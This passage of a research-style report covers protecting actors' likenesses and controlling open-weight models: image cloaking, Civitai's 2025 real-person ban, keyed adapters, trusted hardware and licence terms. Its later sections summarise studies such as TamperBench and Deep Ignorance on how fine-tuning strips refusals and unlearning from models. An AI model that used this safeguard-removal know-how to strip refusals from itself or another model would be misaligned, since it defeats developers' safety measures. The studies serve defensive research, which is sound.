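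These are good results on unprocessed pictures. Jia and colleagues tested other training methods and another base model, but report no test in which the attacker first tries to clean the pictures. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also finds that older protections fail against zero-shot copying, and reports that its method withstands post-processing and attackers who adapt to it.

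*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) has the best side-by-side evidence on cleaning. The researchers protected four photographs of each of ten people and trained an adapter on each set. Their score multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the similarity of those faces, so a lower score means better protection. PDM is their own method.

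| Protection | Unprocessed | After JPEG compression | After regeneration by an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.408 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.409 |
| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.413 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.411 |

Anti-DreamBooth lost nearly all its effect after JPEG compression, which websites apply to uploaded pictures. MetaCloak kept most of its effect, but the effect was small to begin with. PDM worked far better than either, but once an image model redrew the photographs, no method in the table worked better than leaving them unprotected.

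PDM's advantage comes from making the model's errors consistent. Let r_p be the model's error on a protected photograph and r_t its error on a fixed, unrelated picture. PDM tries to increase

⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

which is the size of the first error in the direction of the second. If r_p is (3, 1) and r_t points along the first entry, the result is 3. Because all of a person's photographs push in the same direction, the adapter learns one consistent mistake. Making r_p equal to r_t sounds similar but works much worse, since it can shrink the error that the attacker's training is trying to shrink.

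A perturbation also has to work on models its designer never saw. When Park and colleagues trained on SDXL, a newer base model, PDM reduced the score from 0.662 without protection to 0.461, but pictures with Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.693, higher than unprotected ones. Strangers who have saved a photograph can wait for a better model, and the actor cannot update their copies.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, reached a similar conclusion about four protections, including Anti-DreamBooth. For one person, Anti-DreamBooth reduced face similarity from 0.69 to 0.40. Ordinary image filters raised it to 0.55, and regeneration to between 0.61 and 0.66. The paper's main figures all come from that person's photographs, though it reports the same trend for others.

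*Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It perturbs the compressed form of a picture instead of its pixels, and reports that copying still failed after fairly strong regeneration, up to a point. Regeneration strong enough to remove the perturbation might also alter the face, so a protection can be useful without surviving every level of regeneration.

These experiments protected existing photographs, which addresses the public route. To address rebuilding, a host could perturb every picture its likeness model generates. PDM takes about one second per picture, compared with 28 minutes for MetaCloak, so the time required is no longer prohibitive. However, someone holding a released adapter would not run that step. Unprotected pictures from earlier in a star's career are a further problem.

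*SafeSpeech* (2025) applies the idea to voices and assumes that an attacker will notice the perturbation and try to remove it. Voices may be harder to protect from speech models that clone well from noisy recordings, although a perturbation designed to mislead a model differs from ordinary noise.

### Marks that pass into a copy

A licensor who cannot prevent a copy may still want to recognise it. *TTS-Guard* (2026) describes how the owner of a speech model can test a suspicious service by sending it chosen voice clips and sentences. It assumes the copier obtained the model's own weights through a leak, an insider or a reseller. A model rebuilt from recordings has different weights, so the test is unlikely to match it to the original.

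The licensor needs a mark in the outputs that a new model will learn along with the face. The tests with watermarked celebrity photographs showed that some marks do pass into an adapter, unless somebody removes them first. Zero-shot copying is a harder case because the face-recognition network keeps only the information that helps identify a person, and a watermark doesn't help with that.

If a film studio's fingerprint survives in the copy, that still would not show that the studio's adapter leaked, because the copier may have built the copy from a few frames of the finished film.

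### What the licensed model still offers

A copy made from a few pictures or a few seconds of audio contains only what was in them. Wang and colleagues found something comparable when they trained a near-perfect copy of a classifier on the victim's own training data but with a different base model. The copy agreed with the original much more closely on pictures from the task than on unrelated ones. Similarly, a voice model copied from calm narration contains no information about how the actor shouts or whispers, so any shouts or whispers it produces are guesses.

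*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared voice-cloning systems on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS was the most intelligible but trailed on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, which is a large part of what a producer pays an actor for.

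A licensor can supply studio recordings made to cover the full range. The actor can also correct a bad reading or record a missing emotion. Languages give her another advantage, though it may not last. *Alania-2* scored only 0.41 for similarity when it cloned a voice from English recordings into Turkish, but a larger model trained on the same data scored 0.64.

The licence also gives the buyer permission to use the likeness, which a copy cannot. A bank that runs an advert in a cloned voice without permission can expect a claim under laws like New York's, since it is easy to find and can pay damages, so even a perfect copy is a poor substitute for the licence. An anonymous user who wants the actor to say something obscene gets no benefit from permission and may accept a rough likeness, so three seconds of her audiobook could be enough.

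## Civitai's ban on real-person models, and attempts to lock released files

In May 2025, Civitai, the most active site for sharing image models, removed every model of a real person. Until then, anyone could download face adapters of celebrities from the site. The removal is the largest known attempt to take back likeness models after their release. Few of the people portrayed seem to have agreed to the models, so this was not a licence dispute, but a licensor whose contract has expired faces much the same task.

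### How many models there were

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt used Civitai's public interface to collect every model its maker had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times, an average of about 433 each. Four in five were LoRA adapters. A small group made many of them, and one user had uploaded 975.

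Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different counting method and got a similar result. They counted the adapters with a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data, which were 33,804 of the site's 221,304, or 15.27%. To identify the people depicted, they gave the cleaned-up file names and tags to three language models and kept only names that at least two of the three agreed on, which left 8,243 different people. The true number is probably higher, since the language models could recognise only people with some public record.

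Many of the people depicted were not celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. They also hand-labelled a separate set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women, and none of the descriptions suggested that the person had consented.

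Users could also pay to have a new model made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests, called bounties, from October 2023 to January 2025. A language model picked out the requests that seemed to concern real people, and a human reviewer checked each one. Of the 323 that remained, 299 had example pictures that Civitai rated as safe for work, and 24 had explicit ones. The count of 24 may be too low, because the language model rejected explicit pictures and had to classify those requests by their text.

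Civitai had always banned explicit pictures of real people from its site, but it allowed the models that could make them. The tame pictures on the site are therefore not a reliable guide to how people used the models. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users usually got around the rule. They downloaded a model of a person and another of a sexual act, combined them on their own computers and posted the results elsewhere. This is another case of the second-adapter problem, and Civitai's content rule didn't prevent it because it covered only what people posted on Civitai.

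### Payment pressure and the May 2025 ban

In early May 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on adult content and real people to satisfy its card payment processor, but the processor still dropped the site. Card payments were to stop on 23 May, after which users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, banned all models and images based on real people. The ban applied even to innocent content, such as fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai wrote that the change was required "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be completed that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had just signed.

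Neither law obviously required Civitai to delete a family-friendly Indiana Jones model. The payment partners' deadline better explains how much Civitai removed and how quickly. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another host, "temporarily" restricted models of celebrities in July because of pressure from payment processors.

The ban made no exception for consent, so an actor who had uploaded an adapter of her own face would have lost it too. Civitai said it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might let "compliant likeness models" return. Hawkins and colleagues had similarly suggested that platforms ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person. Without such evidence, a host can't tell a licensed adapter from an unlicensed one, because the files look alike and may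 even have been trained on the same photographs.

### Re-uploads on Hugging Face

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, published in July 2025. The figure is well above earlier counts but believable, because users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May, not counting untagged models.

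Some users had started copying the site as soon as they heard about the payment processor's demands, weeks before the ban. They organised on Discord, a chat service, where their group grew from just over 100 members in late May to several hundred in July. By then, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website matched the old names to the new locations.

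A reporter traced the files with a list from Wagner and Cetinic that gave each deleted model's name, old address and hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face could presumably have checked its uploads against the same list, which would have found exact copies under any name, but not altered copies.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer, a publication about AI, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some but not all of the models on a list the publication had sent, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most.

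It is unclear whether the models broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover all of these files. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade a model of a real person. Transformer had a stronger case that the rules were broken, because file names and descriptions showed that many of the models it found were for making pornography. Most were meant for use with image generators built for pornography. LoRAShield's tests did not cover this kind of switch to another base model, which seems to have been routine here.

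About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one site within two months. Given nearly 15 million downloads, far more copies must survive, but most are on private computers where nobody else can find them. Wagner and Cetinic conclude that files released into open ecosystems "cannot be fully recalled". That is surely right, though the ban had some effect. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of nonconsensual images who complained about losing access to the models. Civitai also removed many files sooner than archivists had expected, and one archivist said thousands were gone before anybody could save them.

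### Photo-editing tools in 2026

By mid-2026, attention had moved from adapters of named people to tools that need no adapter. With these tools, a user uploads one photograph of anyone and asks an image-editing model to undress the person. Hugging Face runs many such tools on its own machines as "Spaces", small web programs that its users write.

In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics used a language model to read the source code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. Only 3.6%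 of the requests involved recognisable individuals, so deleting celebrity adapters would not protect most of the people in those photographs.

US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings on 30 July. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites press reports that the company had admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools. The company had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked for an explanation by 20 August.

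Hugging Face's argument has some merit, because the company hosts 1.5 million Spaces and each runs its own code. But the argument is much weaker for Spaces than for downloads. Spaces run on Hugging Face's machines, so the company could refuse to run a popular image editor that has no filter, whereas it can't stop someone from running a downloaded adapter on a laptop.

On 16 June, shortly before the AI Forensics audit, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026 if the EU's member governments formally adopted it. It targets sexual images, so it does not seem to cover an unlicensed adapter that puts an actor in a car advert.

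### Recalling a licensed file

A licensor is in a much better position than the women depicted in models on Civitai. The audiobook publisher is a single company with a known address, and it has signed a contract. If it hasn't shared the voice model, there may be only three or four copies. The actor can demand their deletion, ask for a certificate confirming it, and sue if the certificate is false. A YouTuber whose likeness model had been downloaded 433 times by strangers had none of these options.

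But this advantage lasts only while everyone with the file has signed an agreement. Once it leaks, a licensed adapter is as hard to control as an unlicensed one, and possibly harder, since people have more reason to keep a model trained on studio recordings.

A fixed-term licence also gives its holder time to copy the model before the deletion date. Civitai's users had a few weeks' warning and saved thousands of models. Under a 24-month licence, a dishonest publisher or one careless employee has two years to make a copy.

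The actor can prepare for a leak by keeping the hash of every file she delivers and sending the list to the large hosts when the licence ends. This is easy and would catch re-uploads of unaltered files. To catch an altered copy, she would need a watermark that survives the alteration. Neither method helps with a copy that never appears in public, which could be stopped only if the file itself stopped working.

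### Weights that work only with a key

One way to make a file useless to strangers is to scramble its weights. A LoRA adapter's correction to the base model is BA, and AuthenLoRA puts its licensee mark in a small r × r matrix between B and A. A lock can use the same place. The owner picks a random matrix K that has an inverse, keeps it secret, and releases B together with

A′ = KA

Someone who loads this file in the normal way gets BKA, which is a different correction from the one the owner trained. A licensee who has the key undoes the scrambling:

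BK⁻¹A′ = BK⁻¹KA = BA

In a toy adapter, B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), A has rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), and K swaps the two rows of A. For the input (1, 0), the original adapter adds (2, 0) to the layer's output, while the scrambled one adds (0, 2), which is the same size but points in the wrong direction. Over many layers, the picture would no longer show the actor, but swapping the rows back restores her likeness.

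The lock adds hardly any computation. For a matrix 1,024 wide and an adapter of rank 32, unlocking takes about a million multiplications, which the program does once, when it loads the file. After that, the adapter runs at its usual speed.

The lock is also weak because an attacker doesn't need to guess the key, which has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possibilities at rank 32 even if it only reorders the rows. The scrambled file still contains everything the adapter learned, so an attacker with a few photographs of the actor can train the missing matrix instead. That means finding 1,024 numbers for each adapted matrix, compared with 65,536 for a new adapter of the same rank. A locked file could therefore give a stranger a head start on building the likeness.

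Another version trains the lock into the adapter's behaviour. The adapter learns to draw the actor only if a secret signal k accompanies the prompt, and to do nothing otherwise. The training could minimise

E‖ε(z, c, k) − n‖² + λE‖ε(z, c, ∅) − ε₀(z, c)‖²

In this formula, z is a noisy picture of the actor, c is the prompt, n is the noise in the picture, and ∅ is the absence of the key. The noise predictions of the adapted and base models are ε and ε₀. The first term trains the adapter to reproduce the actor's face when the key is present. The second term trains the adapted model to match the base model when the key is absent, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

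An attacker without the key could train this adapter a little further on a few pictures of her, to attach the face to ordinary prompts. Further training restored Van Gogh's style within 100 steps in most of the models from which researchers had erased it, and there is no obvious reason why a hidden face would take longer to recover.

Ordinary encryption is better than either version at keeping strangers out, because an encrypted file can't be used as a starting point for training. But each of the three does little to restrain the licensee. The publisher needs the key to run the adapter, and once it has used the key, it can save the working weights from its computer's memory and never need the key again. A program that checks the date before unlocking the file doesn't help much, because the publisher controls the computer and can change the program or the clock.

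### Encrypted weights on secure hardware

To bind the licensee as well, the weights have to run on the licensee's machine without the licensee being able to read them. Some processors offer this. They can set aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's own administrator cannot read. The chip can also prove to an outsider which program is running there, which is called attestation. A licence could work as follows:

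1. The actor's agent encrypts the adapter and stores the key on a server. The encrypted file can then travel by email.
2. The publisher starts an agreed program in the protected area. The chip computes the program's hash, which would change if anyone had removed the content filter.
3. The server sends a random number, so that the publisher cannot reuse an old answer. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hash and a public encryption key that the program has just created. The signature depends on a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
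4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If both are right, it encrypts the adapter's key so that only this program can read it.
5. The program unlocks the adapter inside the protected area. It checks every request against the licence before it generates anything.

The publisher can get around the licence's end date by setting its machine's clock back, so the server can instead issue permits for a fixed amount of work, say 500 sentences. The program counts the sentences in protected memory. If someone restarts the program, it loses the key and has to contact the server again. A publisher that disconnected the machine from the internet on the last day of the licence could generate at most 500 more sentences.

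Image and speech models usually run on graphics chips, which need their own protection. Some recent data-centre chips have it, but gaming cards generally don't, so a small studio might have to rent a suitable machine. The slowdown should be modest for a likeness model, because the main extra work is encrypting data sent between the processor and the graphics chip, and little is sent after the model has loaded. A base model of about 4 gigabytes is sent once. After that, each job sends a line of text to the graphics chip and returns a picture of less than a megabyte.

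If only the 8-megabyte adapter were protected and the public base model ran outside to save money, the publisher could reconstruct the adapter. The publisher could see what goes into each adapted layer and what the adapter adds, and a matrix is easy to work out from such pairs. Suppose the adapter's correction has rows (0.3, 0, −0.1), (0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.2). The input (1, 0, 0) returns (0.3, 0, 0.6), which is the first column, and two more independent inputs are enough to find the rest. A matrix 1,024 wide takes 1,024 independent inputs. A generator passes many inputs through each layer for every picture, so an afternoon's normal work could be enough. Either the whole model has to run in the protected area, or the program has to disguise everything that crosses the area's boundary.

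In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a machine can extract secrets from this kind of hardware. The chipmakers say they did not design it to resist such attacks. This is a problem for a likeness licence because a publisher that keeps the machine in its own office has full physical access to it. The actor could insist that the model run in someone else's data centre. She would then be trusting the data centre and the chipmaker, who have less reason than the publisher to want a copy of her voice.

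### The audiobook licence under a hardware lock

Such a lock could enforce more of the audiobook licence than any other control on a released file. After 24 months, the server stops issuing permits and the publisher's copy stops working, even if nobody deletes it. The server could also withhold permits during a strike and resume them afterwards, as the 2026 UK actors' agreement might require. The publisher can pass on the encrypted file, but it won't open on a machine that the server has not approved. Further training is impossible if the approved program has no training function. The program can also block a second adapter or a different base model, which an edit to the weights cannot do.

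The clause about a single series is partly enforceable, because the program could refuse any sentence outside the approved manuscripts, apart from the listener's name. For the ban on sexual and political content, the hardware proves that the agreed filter ran, but not that it works well. For example, Epic's filters were presumably running when Darth Vader swore. The actor's agent could approve a better filter and have the server reject the old program, so every copy would have the new filter by its next permit.

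In effect, the publisher would run a hosted service that it could not secretly change. That would have addressed one weakness in the Lovo case, where the company accused of the misuse would also have run any access control, but Lovo would still have had the actors' original recordings. Honest licensees would also lose the voice if the agent's server shut down, just as the cameos disappeared when OpenAI closed Sora.

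The lock can't enforce the clause about the UK and Ireland, which depends on where shops sell the finished recording. It also can't stop the publisher from selling old recordings after the 24 months or using an approved sentence in the wrong place. The program can watermark the audio before it leaves the protected area, and the publisher couldn't switch this off. But the audio has to play on any listener's phone, so it must leave as an ordinary file that plays without a permission check. A bank could copy a sentence from chapter nine into an advert without ever contacting the server. Someone could also train a new voice model on the same chapter, and that model would have no lock, filter or expiry date.

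## Open-weight language models released under use restrictions

A hardware lock works only if the licensor can decide which machines may open the file. A company that releases an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, gives up that control. Many of these companies still attach conditions of use. They are in roughly the same position as an actor who posts her own voice adapter on a public site with a list of things nobody may make it say.

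Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

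### RAIL, Llama and Gemma terms

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people copy, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. Anyone who passes the model on, changed or not, has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. Developers can assemble a RAIL licence by choosing from 25 clauses.

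Meta's own licence for Llama includes a policy that prohibits certain high-risk uses. The Llama 2 licence also forbade using the model's output to improve any other language model. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to begin the name of any derived model with "Llama". Google's terms for its Gemma models restrict sexually explicit content, among other things, and require anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

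Use restrictions are common among leading open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in a sample of the top 500, 17.8% had a custom licence with a use policy and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate policy. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, covered 61.4%.

Many of the restrictions limit the purpose a model can be used for, just as the audiobook licence limits use to one series. A fraudulent email can be word for word the same as an honest one, so no filter could separate them by their text.

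### Terms that disappear on the way

Clauses that require the licence terms to be passed on often fail in practice. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models to 140,000 software projects. Developers who built a model into an application replaced its restrictive clauses with permissive terms 35.5% of the time. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed whole supply chains across Hugging Face and GitHub and found that 37.5% dropped at least one category of licence.

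*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models, found that models built from other models tended to drift from restrictive licences, including those of Llama, Gemma and the RAIL family, towards permissive ones. Some models under a licence that forbids commercial use had descendants under the MIT licence, which allows people to sell copies.

Much of the failure to pass on use policies is probably carelessness. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels, where the main duty is to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the models had both, compared with 74.2% of applications. People who leave out standard licence text are unlikely to pass on a use policy.

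These figures count license labels, not forbidden uses. Someone can strip Llama's terms from a translation tool and never use it in a way the terms forbid. The problem is that the next user, who downloads the tool under a permissive label, has no reason to suspect it carries any restrictions.

Software could correct many of the labels. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. But a correct label only informs people of the restrictions, and *Don't Trust the Label* warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". It advises them to add a contract or gated access, which requires people to get the developer's approval before they can download the model.

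### Whether the terms bind anyone

Even a user who has read the terms may be free to ignore them. A software licence gives permission to do things that copyright would otherwise let the owner forbid. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, and argue that it probably doesn't cover the outputs either. If they are right, breaking the licence does not infringe copyright.

A developer can still argue that the user broke a contract, but some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term against copying something that copyright law leaves free. Another obstacle is privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties. If one user posts a model's answers online and a rival company trains on them, the rival never agreed to the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building rival models to fare worse than bans on harmful use, because competition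 law may defeat bans on building rivals.

They also point out that developers had not asked a court to decide the question. Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion and similar image generators prohibit sexual images of people without their consent. Users have widely broken that rule, but as of 2024 no developer had sued them for it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue operators of websites that misused open models, but under California's law on unfair business practices rather than a licence.

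One reply is that lawsuits are expensive and the defendants hard to find, but Henderson and Lemley answer that some of the companies are among the largest in the world and could afford the lawyers. A better reply is that a contract can sometimes be enforced without copyright. If a company clicks "accept" to get a gated model and then breaks the terms, some courts may well hold it to them. The contract would still not cover anyone who gets a copy from someone else.

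Legislators can also require certain licence terms by law. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to oblige their licensees to keep a hidden disclosure in generated content. Developers must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the disclosure. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that forbid the harmful uses directly. Licence terms can also have some effect without a court, because cautious companies follow them and a host can cite them when it removes a model.

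An actor has a stronger legal position than these developers because her claim under New York's Sections 50 and 51 is based on her own voice and face and doesn't depend on whether anybody owns the weights.

### Refusals and how further training removes them

Most developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are easy to remove from a model whose weights are available, and sometimes from a hosted one. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to produce a version of ChatGPT without its safeguards.

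In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a defence called TAR, which simulates such attacks during training. In simplified form, it minimises

L_keep(θ) + λE[L_safe(a(θ))]

where θ is the model's weights and a(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L_keep is the error on ordinary tasks, L_safe measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and λ balances the two. The average runs over many simulated attacks. If training succeeds, it finds weights from which an attacker makes little progress.

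Developers of defences against hostile training often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams later attacked the same methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps, a figure that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test to settle such disagreements. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, most of them forms of further training, and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. They scored each resulting model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that answers with nonsense is no use to an attacker.

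Every model failed, scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness under the most effective attack against it. Size gave no protection, since one attack produced a score of 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 0.83 on the 8-billion version. Ordinary training on harmless data also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent.

TAR lowered the worst score for the smaller Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model do much worse on the knowledge test. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 0.18 on that test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one. Random guessing would give about 0.1. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

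Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the score for a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned it against that attack. Under the full attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. Such defences may still be useful against accidental damage, much as SHACE kept the erased concept of a gun from returning after training on a dog.

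### Filtering the training data

TamperBench concentrated on models that can help with harmful requests but refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing biology documents that might help somebody make a weapon. They tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

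The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. The strict version removed all the others, while a gentler version sent some of them to a classifier that assessed their meaning. Filtering with the gentler version took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside biology.

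O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

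The usual explanation is that safeguards added late in training hide knowledge without removing it. Refusal is a single behavior and the answers are still in the weights, so a few dozen training examples can undo refusal on every topic at once. By contrast, a model that has never seen a thousand separate facts has to learn each of them, and learning one may not help much with the next.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The biology documents and tests they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

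Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues add that its success depends on how developers carry it out, citing an ineffective attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss.

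### The October 2026 retest

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that casts doubt on how much of this resistance comes from the model's lack of information. It starts from the fact that two models can behave identically and still learn at very different speeds.

Their simplest example has only two weights, a and b. The model multiplies its input by both, so its output is abx. The correct output is x, where x is 1 or −1, and the error is ½(ab − 1)². If a = 0, the model always outputs 0, whether b is 1 or 0, so neither version contains any information about the right answer. But when b is 1, raising a reduces the error, and a single training step of size 1 makes a = 1 and the error 0. When both weights are 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so ordinary training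 leaves both at 0.

Large models also have many arrangements of weights that give the same outputs. Rosati and colleagues switched the *Deep Ignorance* models to other such arrangements, which takes little compute and needs no training or data. They then trained each model for 293 steps on questions from the same biology test.

| Model | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on new questions |
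|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rearranged to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rearranged to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rearranging the filtered model removed its advantage on the trained questions. On new questions, the rearranged model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered model, but with only three runs of each, the gap could be due to chance. Rearranging the unfiltered model made it learn at least as slowly as the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text.

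Rosati and colleagues call the earlier results artefacts of how the weights were arranged. Their test cannot support so strong a claim, because O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps and on scientific text instead of test questions. The retest does show that a developer cannot measure a model's resistance by testing only the published form, because an attacker will pick whichever equivalent form learns fastest.

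Suppressed knowledge has the same weakness. In one run with a very small language model, a rearrangement cut the time to recover an unlearned ability from 280 steps to 25. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for developers to test the worst case across everything a user might do to the weights, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging. It reports that current safeguards typically fail across this range.

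### Why a likeness has to stay in

A chatbot can still be useful if its developer leaves out weapons biology, but a likeness model has to know the actor's face. Her licence permits some pictures of her and forbids others, and both kinds require the same knowledge of her face. Restrictions on a likeness model therefore have to suppress something the model can nearly do already, and that approach failed throughout TamperBench.

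The developer of a base model could filter an actor's photographs out of the training data, which would avoid the need for concept erasure later. But this would delay an attacker only until they collected the missing data, which takes just three to five photographs for a face, compared with an expensive collection of scientific documents for the biology test.

Instant voice cloning corresponds closely to putting the missing passage in the prompt, since the user's clip supplies the voice.

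Leaving the forbidden content out of a model might be easier than leaving out the person. A studio could insist on a base model whose developer had removed explicit images from the training data. The likeness adapter would then have little explicit content to draw on, unless someone loaded it into another base model or added a second adapter that supplied that content.

### Watermarks in open-weight language models

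Text watermarking usually biases a model towards a secret, random set of words called the green list. A single green word is not evidence of a watermark, but an unusually high number in a long text suggests one. A hosted service can favour these words during generation, but the watermark for an open-weight model or a released adapter has to be in the weights.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put it into a few parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. Their method, WoE, trains three secretly chosen experts to favour green words. To check a text, the owner runs it through a private copy of the model to find where those three experts would have acted, then counts the green words that follow. The score is

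Z = (H − Σμ) / √Σμ(1 − μ)

where H is the number of green words at those places and μ is the chance of a green word there in the unmarked model. In a text of 300 tokens, the experts might act at 100 places. If μ is 0.25 at each, an unmarked text should have about 25 green words. A text with 38 scores 3.0.

WoE detected an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts across eight models, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts. Te Lintelo and colleagues then trained two marked models on ordinary web text for another 1,000 steps and compared WoE with two older marks. KGW-D teaches a whole model to favour green words, and GaussMark adds small random changes to some of the weights. The table shows the share of texts each method detected before and after this training.

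| Watermark | OLMoE, before and after | DeepSeek, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3%, 60.4% | 91.6%, 65.5% |
| GaussMark | 88.1%, 38.5% | 86.3%, 37.2% |
| KGW-D | 90.1%, 17.2% | 85.8%, 18.6% |

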